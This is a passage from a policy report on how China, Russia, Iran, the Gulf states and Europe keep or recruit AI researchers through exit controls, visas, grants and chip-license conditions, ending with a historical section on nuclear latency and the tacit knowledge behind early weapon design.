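Article 13 of Order 837, which regulates Chinese investment abroad, bars investors from getting around export controls by sending technical staff to another country, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training there. Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that Chinese investors may not transfer prohibited technology in these ways and need authorization to transfer restricted technology. A Chinese company with a laboratory in Singapore therefore has to check what its engineers know before sending them there. The article does not seem to cover an engineer who resigns and takes a job at Google, because she is not an investor.

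Article 4 of China's Order 841 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or similar rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security", in the translation from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), is mostly about safety warnings for tourists and doesn't mention technology. Article 4 limits exit bans on two other grounds to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for bans on this ground. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily cover most AI cases.

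Lawyers disagree about when the order allows exit bans. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, Song and Guan (2026) write for the Chinese law firm Han Kun that the order creates no general approval system, and that officials may stop someone from leaving only if they have broken a rule, not just because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 as a legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even without a violation.

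Song and Guan's reading is closer to the wording of Article 4, but it may not help the engineer much. Article 12 of China's older exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets the government bar any citizen from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests, and it does not require a violation.

The approval requirement that Bloomberg described singles people out by their work, which Song and Guan say Order 841 does not permit. It must rest on something else, perhaps the older law or an unpublished instruction. Officials may not need a legal basis at all, because a founder who depends on the state for permits, customers and chips is unlikely to challenge the requirement in court. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects that outsiders will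 learn only from actual cases how widely Beijing applies the new order.

### Russia after February 2022

Russia lost technical workers in two waves. The first followed the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, as foreign companies withdrew and sanctions cut Russian firms off from suppliers and customers. The second followed President Putin's mobilization order of September 21.

The Russian government reacted to the first wave of departures within a week. On March 2, 2022, Putin signed a decree that promised registered IT companies a zero profit tax rate until the end of 2024 and promised their employees draft deferments and cheap mortgages. To get a deferment, a man of draft age needed a relevant degree and, in most cases, eleven months' work at a registered company in the past year. The mortgage rate was at most 5 percent. It later rose to 6 percent, and the government excluded Moscow and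 St. Petersburg from the program, but the rate was still far below the central bank's, which was 21 percent by late 2024.

These benefits discourage people from quitting. A programmer who leaves a registered company can lose his deferment and, unless he soon finds another such employer, his mortgage rate. The deferment costs the state very little, because it only removes a threat the state created. It does nothing for women or for men too old for the draft, who include most senior researchers. When mobilization came in September, the Defense Ministry exempted graduates in technical jobs at registered companies, but many men left anyway, presumably because they didn't trust the exemption.

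Two different methods give similar figures for how many IT workers left Russia. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce, were outside the country and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. Johannes Wachs (2023), in *Digital traces of brain drain*, followed very active software developers who had listed a Russian location on the code-sharing site GitHub a year before the invasion. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of them listed another country, compared with 2.8 percent of developers from similar countries in the region.

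Another 13.2 percent of the Russian developers had hidden their location, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. The war drove out about 8 percent of the Russian developers if none of the extra 10.8 percent left, and about 19 percent if all of them did. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed and had worked with more colleagues, so Russia lost a larger share of its skill than of its developers.

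Returns are harder to measure. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a Moscow relocation firm estimated, based on its own clients, that 40 to 45 percent of those who left in 2022 had come back. Surveys of emigrants by OutRush, an academic project, found a far smaller share. The true figure is probably in between, because returnees are overrepresented among the firm's clients, while researchers surveying people abroad easily lose touch with those who go home. Neither source gives separate figures for AI researchers.

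The AI engineers who left Russia and now work for Nebius almost certainly won't return. Nebius, formerly the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold the Russian business in 2024. It kept a staff of about 1,300, many of them former Yandex engineers who had moved abroad. They now build data centers with Nvidia chips that Russia cannot lawfully buy.

Russia restricts travel more narrowly than China. People with access to state secrets can lose the right to go abroad for up to five years after their last access, or ten with an extension. Since December 2023, anyone under an exit ban has had to hand in their passport. Treason prosecutions have probably frightened more scientists than the travel bans have. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested three specialists in high-speed flight from one institute in Novosibirsk on treason charges. Their colleagues wrote in an open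 letter that the accusations concerned conference talks and papers that the institute had already checked for secrets. They also wrote that the best students no longer wanted to join them and that talented young staff were leaving science.

### Iran

Iran has been losing researchers for longer. Michael Finn used US tax records to track foreign graduates of American doctoral programs. He found that among those who finished in science and engineering in 2006, 92 percent of Iranians and 85 percent of Chinese were still in the United States five years later.

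Few counts cover computer scientists alone, but Iran's best students in technical subjects leave at high rates. The Iran Migration Observatory, a research group at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, reported in 2022 that about 37 percent of the country's academic olympiad medalists were living abroad, compared with about 15 percent of those who placed in the top thousand in the university entrance exam. The medalists include those from the informatics olympiad, a programming contest.

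Iran tries to slow the departure of researchers with money and alternatives to regular military service. The National Elites Foundation, a government body, gives top students grants, loans and research jobs, and lets some men replace up to two years of military service with a research project. Technology companies that the government certifies as "knowledge-based" get tax relief and can employ men who would otherwise be in the army. A separate program offers Iranians abroad university posts and help starting companies if they come back.

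Iran also makes leaving difficult and expensive. A man who has not done his military service needs special permission to travel, and students have often had to leave a deposit to guarantee their return. Graduates of free public universities must work in Iran for some years or repay the cost of their education before they can get their degree certificates. Applicants to doctoral programs usually need the certificate, though a foreign employer may hire a good programmer without one.

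Sanctions weaken all of these inducements. In Iran, a dollar bought roughly 40,000 rials on the open market at the start of 2018 and more than a million in 2025, so a salary in rials is worth very little to anyone who could earn dollars. A laboratory that cannot lawfully import advanced chips has to buy older ones or pay smugglers. In 2019 GitHub cut Iranian users off from private repositories and some other services to comply with US sanctions, and it did not fully restore access until it obtained a US license in January 2021. The Iranian government also cuts researchers off from online services when it shuts down the internet, as it did for several days during the June 2025 war with Israel.

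Scientists who return to Iran also run personal risks. Omid Kokabee, a laser physicist studying at the University of Texas, visited family there in 2011 and spent more than five years in prison. He says he had refused to do military research. Ahmadreza Djalali, a specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, accepted an invitation to a workshop in Iran in 2016 and was later sentenced to death for espionage. Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists gives others a reason to avoid working for the state.

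Sanctions help Tehran keep some researchers who would otherwise have left, because some foreign governments refuse visas to Iranians, as the United States now mostly does. But a researcher who stays because she can't get a visa may still leave research, since she can earn more writing ordinary software for a client in Dubai. Counting people like her as retained would overstate how many researchers Iran has kept.

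In Russia and Iran, retention mostly means holding researchers who could do better elsewhere. Chinese companies can compete on pay and on the work itself. China's retention rate had already risen to 69 percent in 2025, before the reported approval rules, so those rules can't have caused the increase.

### Whether exit controls work

A government willing to enforce exit controls can keep people in, as the Soviet Union did for decades. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that about a tenth of Soviet mathematicians, more than a thousand people, emigrated after the controls ended, and that the more productive ones were more likely to leave. Many would presumably have left earlier if they could.

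Soviet travel controls kept one prominent physicist in the country but not another. Pyotr Kapitsa worked at Cambridge and went home each summer until 1934, when the authorities refused to let him leave again. They built him an institute and bought his Cambridge equipment, and there he did the work on liquid helium that won him a Nobel Prize. In 1933, George Gamow had persuaded the government to let his wife come with him to a conference in Brussels, and the couple never returned. China's approval rule for families blocks this kind of escape, but only for people already on the list.

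Researchers still abroad can avoid the list by staying there. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns that researchers who return to China can lose the freedom to leave. Damien Ma, whose counts of NeurIPS authors appear earlier, has said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to Nusca. Bloomberg's September report, as summarized by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, says that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody has yet measured whether fewer researchers are returning.

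China has less to lose from exit controls than it did in 2019. In the Carnegie sample for 2025, about 4,060 authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China and about 1,850 worked elsewhere. If exit controls cut the yearly rates of departure and return by one percentage point each, China would keep about 41 people a year who would have left and lose about 18 who would have returned. In the 2019 data, two thirds of such authors worked abroad, so China would have lost about twice as many people as it kept. The balance is less favorable if the average returnee is worth more than the average person who stayed.

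The evidence is better on conferences and joint work, although it comes from other fields. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) found that after Hurricane Isaac forced American political scientists to cancel their 2012 annual meeting, people who had planned to attend became about 16 percent less likely to write a paper together. A longer break does more harm. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examined the years after 1914, when war and then a boycott cut off scientists on each side from those on the other. Those who had relied most on the other side's research published less in leading journals and produced less work that led to Nobel nominations.

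Unlike those scientists, AI researchers today can read most foreign papers online the day they appear, so the loss should be smaller. But they still miss the tacit knowledge that people pass on in conversation. Travel restrictions also hurt Chinese companies that want to expand. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the broadcaster DW, in a remark quoted by Prior, that a company cannot easily replace "a process engineer who cannot board a plane".

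It probably makes sense for Beijing to control the travel of a few dozen people who know a company's most valuable methods, but extending the controls to thousands makes less sense because each person added gives more students abroad a reason to stay there.

### The right to leave one's own country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, provides that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." A state may restrict this right only by law, only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others, and only in ways consistent with the other rights in the treaty.

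In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted those words to mean that a restriction must be proportionate, must be the mildest one that would work, and must remain an exception. For example, a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets, a case that closely fits AI engineers. The committee also objected to rules that keep family members from traveling together or make a woman's travel depend on a man's consent. Iranian law still generally requires a married woman to have her husband's permission for a passport.

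In *Peltonen v. Finland* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that Finland could refuse a passport to a man who had not done his military service. Iran's and Russia's exit rules for conscripts are therefore easier to defend than a ban on leaving based on what a person knows.

Russia and Iran are both bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to leave one's country. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1973 and Iran in 1975. Individual Russians can also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but Iran never accepted that procedure. Russians had a stronger remedy in the European Court of Human Rights until Russia left that system in September 2022. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the court ruled that Russia had violated a former rocket engineer's rights by refusing him a passport because he had once had access to state secrets.

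China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it on the mainland. As a signatory, China must only refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. If China ratified it, Order 841 would meet the requirement that restrictions have a basis in published law, but its open-ended bans might fail the requirement that they be proportionate. An unpublished list of engineers and their children would be hard to justify under either requirement. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong, because Britain extended it there before the 1997 handover and China agreed to keep it in force.

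## How Gulf and European governments recruit researchers

China recruits mainly among its own emigrants, but the Gulf states have few emigrants to call home, so they hire foreigners and build universities and data centers for them to work in. Europe trains plenty of researchers, but many of them leave or join American companies. Since 2025, European governments have tried to offset some of this loss by hiring scientists who want to leave the United States.

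### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in 2019 and recruited Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, to run it. Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent* reports that every student gets a full scholarship, professors don't have to seek research grants, and the faculty numbers more than 100. Academic Jobs, a recruitment site, counts 653 master's and doctoral students of 59 nationalities.

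The university has produced few graduates so far. MBZUAI's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026) describes the class of 2026 as the largest yet, with 129 master's degrees and 11 doctorates. The university had 318 alumni before that, which makes 458 in all. (Digital Watch's figure of more than 700 looks wrong.)

Nearly 80 percent of the university's graduates work in the UAE in their first year after graduating. In 2026, 30 of the 140 graduates were Emirati. If that rate holds for the 2026 class and every Emirati stays, about three quarters of the foreign graduates stay too. That is a good result given that most of them had no ties to the country, but it covers only one year, and the university gives no figure for how many remain after five.

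The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government set up in 2020, hires working researchers in about ten fields, including AI, instead of training students. In 2023 it released Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B, named for their size in billions of parameters, which were then among the strongest open-weight models. The institute trained the larger one on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, using about seven million chip-hours. Renting let it start before the UAE had a large cluster of its own, but it meant an American company could have stopped the work at any time.

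The institute lost some of the people behind Falcon soon afterwards. Engineers from LightOn, a French startup, had helped build the model and its training data. In 2023 three of them founded Adaptive ML, a company based in Paris and New York. A fourth, Guilherme Penedo, joined the AI company Hugging Face, where he built another large public dataset. The institute has kept releasing models, but the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family had 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Falcon 180B.

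MBZUAI's models also depend on foreign help. The university worked on Jais, an Arabic and English model, with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. G42 trained Jais in American data centers on machines from the US chipmaker Cerebras. MBZUAI built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, by further training a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A later version used a base model the university trained itself. MBZUAI also has a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which lets it hire people who would not move to Abu Dhabi. These researchers' papers and models add to the UAE's reputation, but the researchers would still be in California in a crisis.

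An ordinary work permit in the UAE depends on having an employer, and a foreigner who loses her job usually has a few months to find another or leave. Since 2019 the government has offered a "golden visa", now valid for ten years, that does not require an employer. Scientists can get one on the recommendation of a state council, and skilled employees generally qualify with a degree and a salary of at least 30,000 dirhams a month, about $8,200. The UAE has no income tax. Most holders of the visa do not work in AI, as it also goes to property investors, doctors and good students. A 2021 law allows officials to nominate scientists for citizenship, but a researcher cannot apply for it after enough years of residence, as she could in most of Europe.

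*UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (Jassem, 2026) ranks the UAE second in the world for net migration of AI talent. Rankings like this tend to count anyone who lists AI skills on a professional profile, and few of those people could run a large training job. The NeurIPS counts include very few researchers in the region.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia opened King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) on the Red Sea coast in 2009 as a graduate university for all the sciences. It has fewer than 2,000 students and about 200 professors. Students pay no tuition and get housing and a living allowance of $20,000 to $30,000 a year. In 2021 KAUST hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for early work on neural networks that retain information from earlier inputs, to lead its AI program.

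KAUST relies heavily on Chinese researchers. In 2023 about 20 percent of its students and 34 percent of its postdocs were Chinese, according to university figures quoted by DW. One of its professors, the Chinese-American mathematician Jinchao Xu, worked with two institutions in Shenzhen on AceGPT, a model for Arabic. OODA Loop's *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* describes fears inside the university that it would lose access to American chips because of such ties.

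Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025, is meant to be the large employer that KAUST's graduates had lacked. It took over ALLaM, an Arabic model that the state data authority had begun, and put a 34-billion-parameter version into a public chatbot that August. Humain once announced plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. But even before the 2026 war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize using AI over training new models, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Using AI takes many competent engineers but hardly any frontier researchers.

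Saudi Arabia's version of the golden visa is "premium residency". When the scheme began in 2019, permanent residence cost 800,000 riyals (about $213,000), which few researchers would pay. In 2024 the government added a five-year permit for people with special talents, including researchers, that costs 4,000 riyals.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia differ most in where their AI workers studied. Just Security cites a workforce report estimating that about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than 50 percent in Saudi Arabia and more than 90 percent in Israel. Saudi Arabia has many more citizens than the UAE and has sent large numbers of them to university for decades.

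### Chip licenses and Chinese staff

Gulf buyers of American chips have had to accept American conditions on who uses them. The earliest well-documented case is a September 2024 license for a data center that Microsoft runs in the UAE for its partnership with G42. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Microsoft had to keep out personnel from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and could not let people from those countries train models there. Axios's sources also described the limits as covering people physically in China and anyone working for an organization headquartered there. This leaves unclear whether a Chinese citizen who lives in Abu Dhabi and works for an Emirati company would be allowed in.

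G42 does not allow Chinese nationals to work at its data centers, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It had already cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. Such a rule depends on citizenship rather than background. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China but studied in the United States and later became an Emirati citizen.

KAUST's rules are milder and more detailed. Its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers the university's older machines. KAUST checks users against the US government's list of restricted people and organizations, and bans military and intelligence work. The countries whose organizations and nationals may apply include China but not Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Syria. Harbin Institute of Technology is on the US list, so KAUST can't give it an account. A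 former Harbin student who now works at KAUST could apparently still get one, although the same history would probably keep her out of an American doctoral program.

KAUST's newest chips come with tighter limits. In 2023 the university expected its large GPU system, Shaheen III, to be running in 2024 (Lee, *HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East*, 2023). It took ownership of the chips in October 2025, under US license conditions, according to Zawya's *KAUST unveils Shaheen III, the most powerful supercomputer in Middle East*. Waiting for the license probably explains much of the delay. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU* says access to the system's 2,800 chips is restricted while users travel in countries under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese doctoral student who goes home for the new year can't check on a training run. A separate cluster of 128 rented GPUs is closed to any project with outside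 collaborators, even informal ones, according to KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026), though the university doesn't give US rules as the reason.

A full ban on Chinese users would badly hurt KAUST, since about a third of its postdocs would lose access to its best machine. But its president, Edward Byrne, said soon after his appointment in 2024 that he would cut ties with China if they endangered the university's access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

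In November 2025 the US government approved G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover hiring.

Much of this changed for the UAE in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into the group of close American allies. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now buy advanced chips without a license until April 6, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026). State-owned companies and grantees are not covered unless the Bureau lists them by name. A state-funded university such as MBZUAI may therefore need its own approval or have to use G42's machines.

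Just Security notes that the limits on Chinese users were license conditions, so they no longer apply where no license is needed. The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad closes part of that gap, but it applies to customers headquartered in China and the other embargoed countries and does not restrict the nationality of an Emirati company's staff. On paper, G42 may now be freer to hire Chinese researchers than in 2024.

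G42 will avoid hiring anyone who might worry the Commerce Department, whether or not a rule forbids it, because its permission runs out in a few months. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes how the company agreed to build monitoring that lets American officials check who uses its clusters. G42 has also held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW cites.

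### Hiring during the wars of 2025 and 2026

The Gulf's appeal to foreign researchers also depends on safety. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, and Israel bombed a Hamas meeting in Doha that September. Both attacks damaged the Gulf's reputation for safety, but they were over quickly, and the region's big chip approvals came two months after the second.

The war that began in late February 2026 was much worse. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iran attacked the Gulf states, aiming nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the UAE alone. By late August the war had killed 41 people in the Gulf, according to Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026). Iran also hit data centers, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March.

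Gulf Times found that most foreign workers stayed in Dubai despite layoffs and pay cuts in its tourism and service industries. This is weak evidence that AI researchers would stay. The people interviewed stayed because they had nowhere better to go, whereas a researcher who can train language models has offers from several countries.

The evidence on technical hiring is mixed. Lacerda (2026), in *Could a hiring freeze in the Gulf create a talent crisis?*, describes employers delaying recruitment in June while demand for AI skills continued. TradeArabia's *AI hiring gains pace in Gulf, though most industries lag* (2026) reports that the share of professional vacancies listing AI skills had nearly tripled in four years, but most of that growth probably came before the war. MBZUAI announced new professors in August 2026, so it could still recruit, although some of them may have accepted before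 February. Its record class in May is not evidence of the war's effect, because those students arrived well before the war began.

Nobody has published a count of AI researchers who left the Gulf or turned down a job there in 2026. Just Security expects the war to make recruitment harder and points to Israel, where many technology workers have asked to relocate since the war in Gaza began. The UAE has far fewer local workers to fall back on than Israel, which educated most of its own AI workforce.

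### Europe's grants for scientists abroad

European governments saw an opportunity to recruit researchers in 2025, when the Trump administration cut research budgets and made American visas harder to get. In May the European Commission launched Choose Europe for Science, a package of about €500 million for 2025 to 2027, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Choose Europe for Science*. National and regional governments joined in. By January 2026 Europe had 101 schemes to attract or keep researchers, up from 65 in May 2025, according to EURAXESS's *Funding, freedom, new global realities and smart EU tech initiatives*.

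The EU does much of its recruiting through the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists chosen by expert panels. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years, and its Advanced Grants support established ones. Applicants who move to Europe can now request up to €2 million more to set up a laboratory. ERC winners need to spend only half their working time in Europe, so they can keep a part-time post in America, whereas China's overseas fund requires winners to resign from their overseas jobs.

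The results so far, from the ERC, EURAXESS and Times Higher Education, are these:

| | Previous round | Round decided in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Grants: applicants from outside Europe | 45 | 168 |
| Advanced Grants: winners from outside Europe | 4 | 13 |
| Starting Grants: applicants from outside Europe | Fewer than 165 | 246 |
| Starting Grants: winners from outside Europe | 11 | 21 |

The number of winners from abroad has grown a great deal from almost nothing. The 13 Advanced Grant winners from abroad were 4 percent of all Advanced Grant winners, according to the ERC. Times Higher Education's *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls* (2026) found that 20 of the 21 Starting Grant winners from abroad were working in the United States. The success rate for Advanced Grant applicants from abroad stayed at 8 or 9 percent, so the whole increase came from more people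 applying. Only seven of the 13 used the extra relocation money, and some of the others might have come without the campaign.

These grants cover every subject from physics to history, and computer science has one of the 28 panels. If the 34 winners from abroad were spread evenly across the panels, one or two would be computer scientists. Even several times that number would make no difference to Europe's position in AI.

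The ERC has also opened a larger grant of up to €7 million over seven years. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *ERC banks on new ‘super grants’ to attract top researchers* (2026) doubt that the scheme is big enough to change where many scientists work.

### French, German and British schemes

France has been the quickest to name its recruits. Its Choose France for Science program selected 46 academics, including 41 from the United States, eight of them from Columbia University, according to Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026). Klein (2026), in *Europe Is Spending €900 Million to Recruit American Scientists*, puts their combined funding at €30 million, or about €650,000 each. Aix-Marseille University had already set aside €15 million for about twenty researchers from America and received nearly 300 applications. Many applicants studied climate,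 health or society, the fields hit hardest by US research funding cuts.

AI researchers had less reason to apply, since American companies were still competing for them. This is a basic limit on Europe's plan, because most of the scientists whom American policy pushes out are not the ones an excluded state would need to build AI models.

Germany's 1,000 Heads Plus program, launched in 2025, aims to attract a thousand researchers in all subjects through existing funders. An older German program is specific to AI. Since 2020, the Humboldt Foundation has awarded AI professorships worth up to €5 million each over five years to people working abroad. Recipients include Daniel Rückert, who moved from Imperial College London to Munich, and André Platzer, who moved from Carnegie Mellon to Karlsruhe. The original plan was for 30 professors, which is a useful number for training students but small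 compared with the staff of one large American laboratory.

Britain announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund in June 2025 to recruit 60 to 80 researchers from abroad, with their teams. Its Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, but in 2025 a five-year visa cost one applicant about £6,000 upfront, most of it a compulsory charge for the health service. A researcher with a husband and two children had to pay several times that. British universities do well in open competition, and Britain again came first in the European Research Council's latest Advanced Grants, according to Times Higher Education's *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe* (2026).

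The British government has had the most success recruiting AI researchers by offering them work they could do in few other places. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its top advertised salaries, around £145,000, are high for the civil service but low for a frontier laboratory. Its researchers can test some models before release, but only with the cooperation of American companies.

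### Why grants attract few AI researchers

Most research grants pay for assistants, equipment and travel, while the winner's own salary usually stays close to the university's scale. That suits a biologist who has lost an American grant, but an AI researcher compares the offer with industry pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even if the true figure was a third of that, one bonus would roughly match the research funding of all 46 scientists in the French program.

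Grants also buy little computing power. At €2 an hour for a good Nvidia chip, which is a low price, the ERC's €2 million for relocation buys a million chip-hours. Training Falcon 180B took seven million on an older chip. The newer chip is two to three times as fast, so the entire sum would pay for less than half of that 2023 training run, with nothing left for staff.

European researchers can use public supercomputers much larger than KAUST's. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, more than eight times as many as KAUST's system. Isambard-AI in Bristol has about 5,400. But many sciences share these machines, and researchers have to apply for time on them. An engineer at a large company can often start a big experiment the same week.

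A large employer also gives a researcher experienced colleagues and a choice of next jobs. MacroPolo found in its 2022 data that most such employers in Europe are American. In December 2024 three well-known computer vision researchers, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, left Google DeepMind's Zurich office for OpenAI, which opened an office in the city with them. About six months later Meta hired all three. No European company seems to have seriously competed to hire them either time.

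These foreign laboratories are partly a loss for Europe, but they also train its researchers. The founders of Mistral, the leading French AI company, learned to train large models at DeepMind and at Meta's laboratory in Paris, then left in 2023 to start the company. A government that drove such employers away to become more independent would lose the places where its researchers get the most practice.

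The large sums have come from industry. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, more than twice Choose Europe's three-year budget. A company with that much capital can pay researchers in shares and give them a computing cluster to work on. European governments that want AI researchers in particular would probably attract more of them by buying Mistral's services or giving its competitors time on JUPITER than by adding another fellowship.

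The Gulf's approach deals with two of these three problems. Gulf institutions can offer chips and untaxed pay, and an MBZUAI professor doesn't have to write grant proposals. But there are only a few employers, all close to the ruling families, so a researcher who falls out with one may have to leave the country to find similar work.

### If foreign chips or models were cut off

If the United States stopped selling chips to the Gulf and Europe and withdrew access to its models, as it briefly did with Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, both regions would immediately lose rented American computing and American models that run on company servers. Chips already installed would keep working for years, and people could still use open-weight models they had already downloaded.

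The UAE would probably lose most of its researchers. Many came for the chips and the pay, and they could find both elsewhere. A golden visa would let them stay without a job but wouldn't give them a reason to. If a fifth of MBZUAI's 458 graduates are Emirati, as in the class of 2026, the university has trained about 100 citizens, nearly all to master's level. Other Emiratis have studied abroad, and some foreigners have married or settled in the country. Perhaps a few hundred people with serious AI training would remain, though this is little better than a guess. They could run open models and adapt them in Arabic for ministries and companies. Building something like Falcon 180B again would take a core of people who had already led a large training run, and they are the most likely to leave.

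Saudi Arabia would keep a larger share of its AI workforce, since it educated more than half of it. KAUST also has 2,800 chips in the country, enough to train a model of ALLaM's size. KAUST's Chinese postdocs might stay too, because a break with the United States would end the American conditions on their work. The kingdom would then have to get new chips from China, which is short of them.

Europe would keep far more researchers. In the Carnegie sample for 2025, about 700 authors worked in Europe outside Britain, and about 56 percent of them had earned their first degrees there. Most of these people have citizenship, family or a permanent post to keep them there. Staff at Google's Zurich office might lose access to the company's models, but they would still live in Zurich and be looking for work. European employers could then hire them without outbidding Google.

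Public researchers in Europe can already build AI models without a large company. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on up to 4,096 chips of a public machine. Mistral trained a much larger model that year on about 3,000 Nvidia chips. Europeans could keep making models of this kind for as long as their machines lasted, and somewhat bigger ones on the JUPITER supercomputer. Apertus and Mistral's model were well behind the leading American models when they came out, and the gap would widen each year that Europe went without new chips.

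## What scientists did for states seeking a nuclear option

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. Japan is the usual example. It enriches uranium, keeps several tons of separated plutonium at home and employs thousands of nuclear engineers, all for a civilian power industry. A government that keeps this ability on purpose is hedging. Sweden did this for part of the Cold War, putting off a decision on the bomb while its scientists continued related research. Specialists often measure latency by breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. American officials put Iran's at two or three months before the 2015 nuclear agreement and at one or two weeks by the summer of 2024. Breakout time does not include the months or years that designers would then need to turn the material into a weapon.

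Many states have stopped at latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon if they ever need one. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp says that most of the countries that developed enrichment technology on their own, such as Italy, seem satisfied with that ability.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium made in a reactor or uranium enriched to about 90 percent uranium-235. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, lists other requirements, including physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and an institution able to manage a large project. The scientists designed the weapon, ran the enrichment plants and judged which foreign designs were worth copying.

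### Designing the weapon

The physicists who planned the American bomb in 1942 thought the design would be easy once they had the fissile material. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, expected about six theorists to be enough. The laboratory was first planned for 38 scientists and assistants, but by 1945 it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Many of the extra people worked on practical problems that nobody had expected to be hard, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives all around the core go off almost simultaneously and squeeze it. The Los Alamos physicists treated implosion too mathematically until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, gave them an intuitive grasp of it.

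The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi told this history in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only fifty to seventy good designers. Designers learned when to trust their computer models by working under older colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. One designer tried and failed to put this knowledge into a classified textbook.

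The Soviet Union was one of two countries that tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. In 1945 it had a detailed diagram and description of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. His staff had to repeat the American calculations and experiments, and the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

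More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and some wrote a manual from memory. But they hadn't done every job there and knew little about working with plutonium. In 1944 Britain had planned for a staff of fewer than 400 across all its atomic research, but by 1952 it had more than 1,000 people working on the weapon alone.

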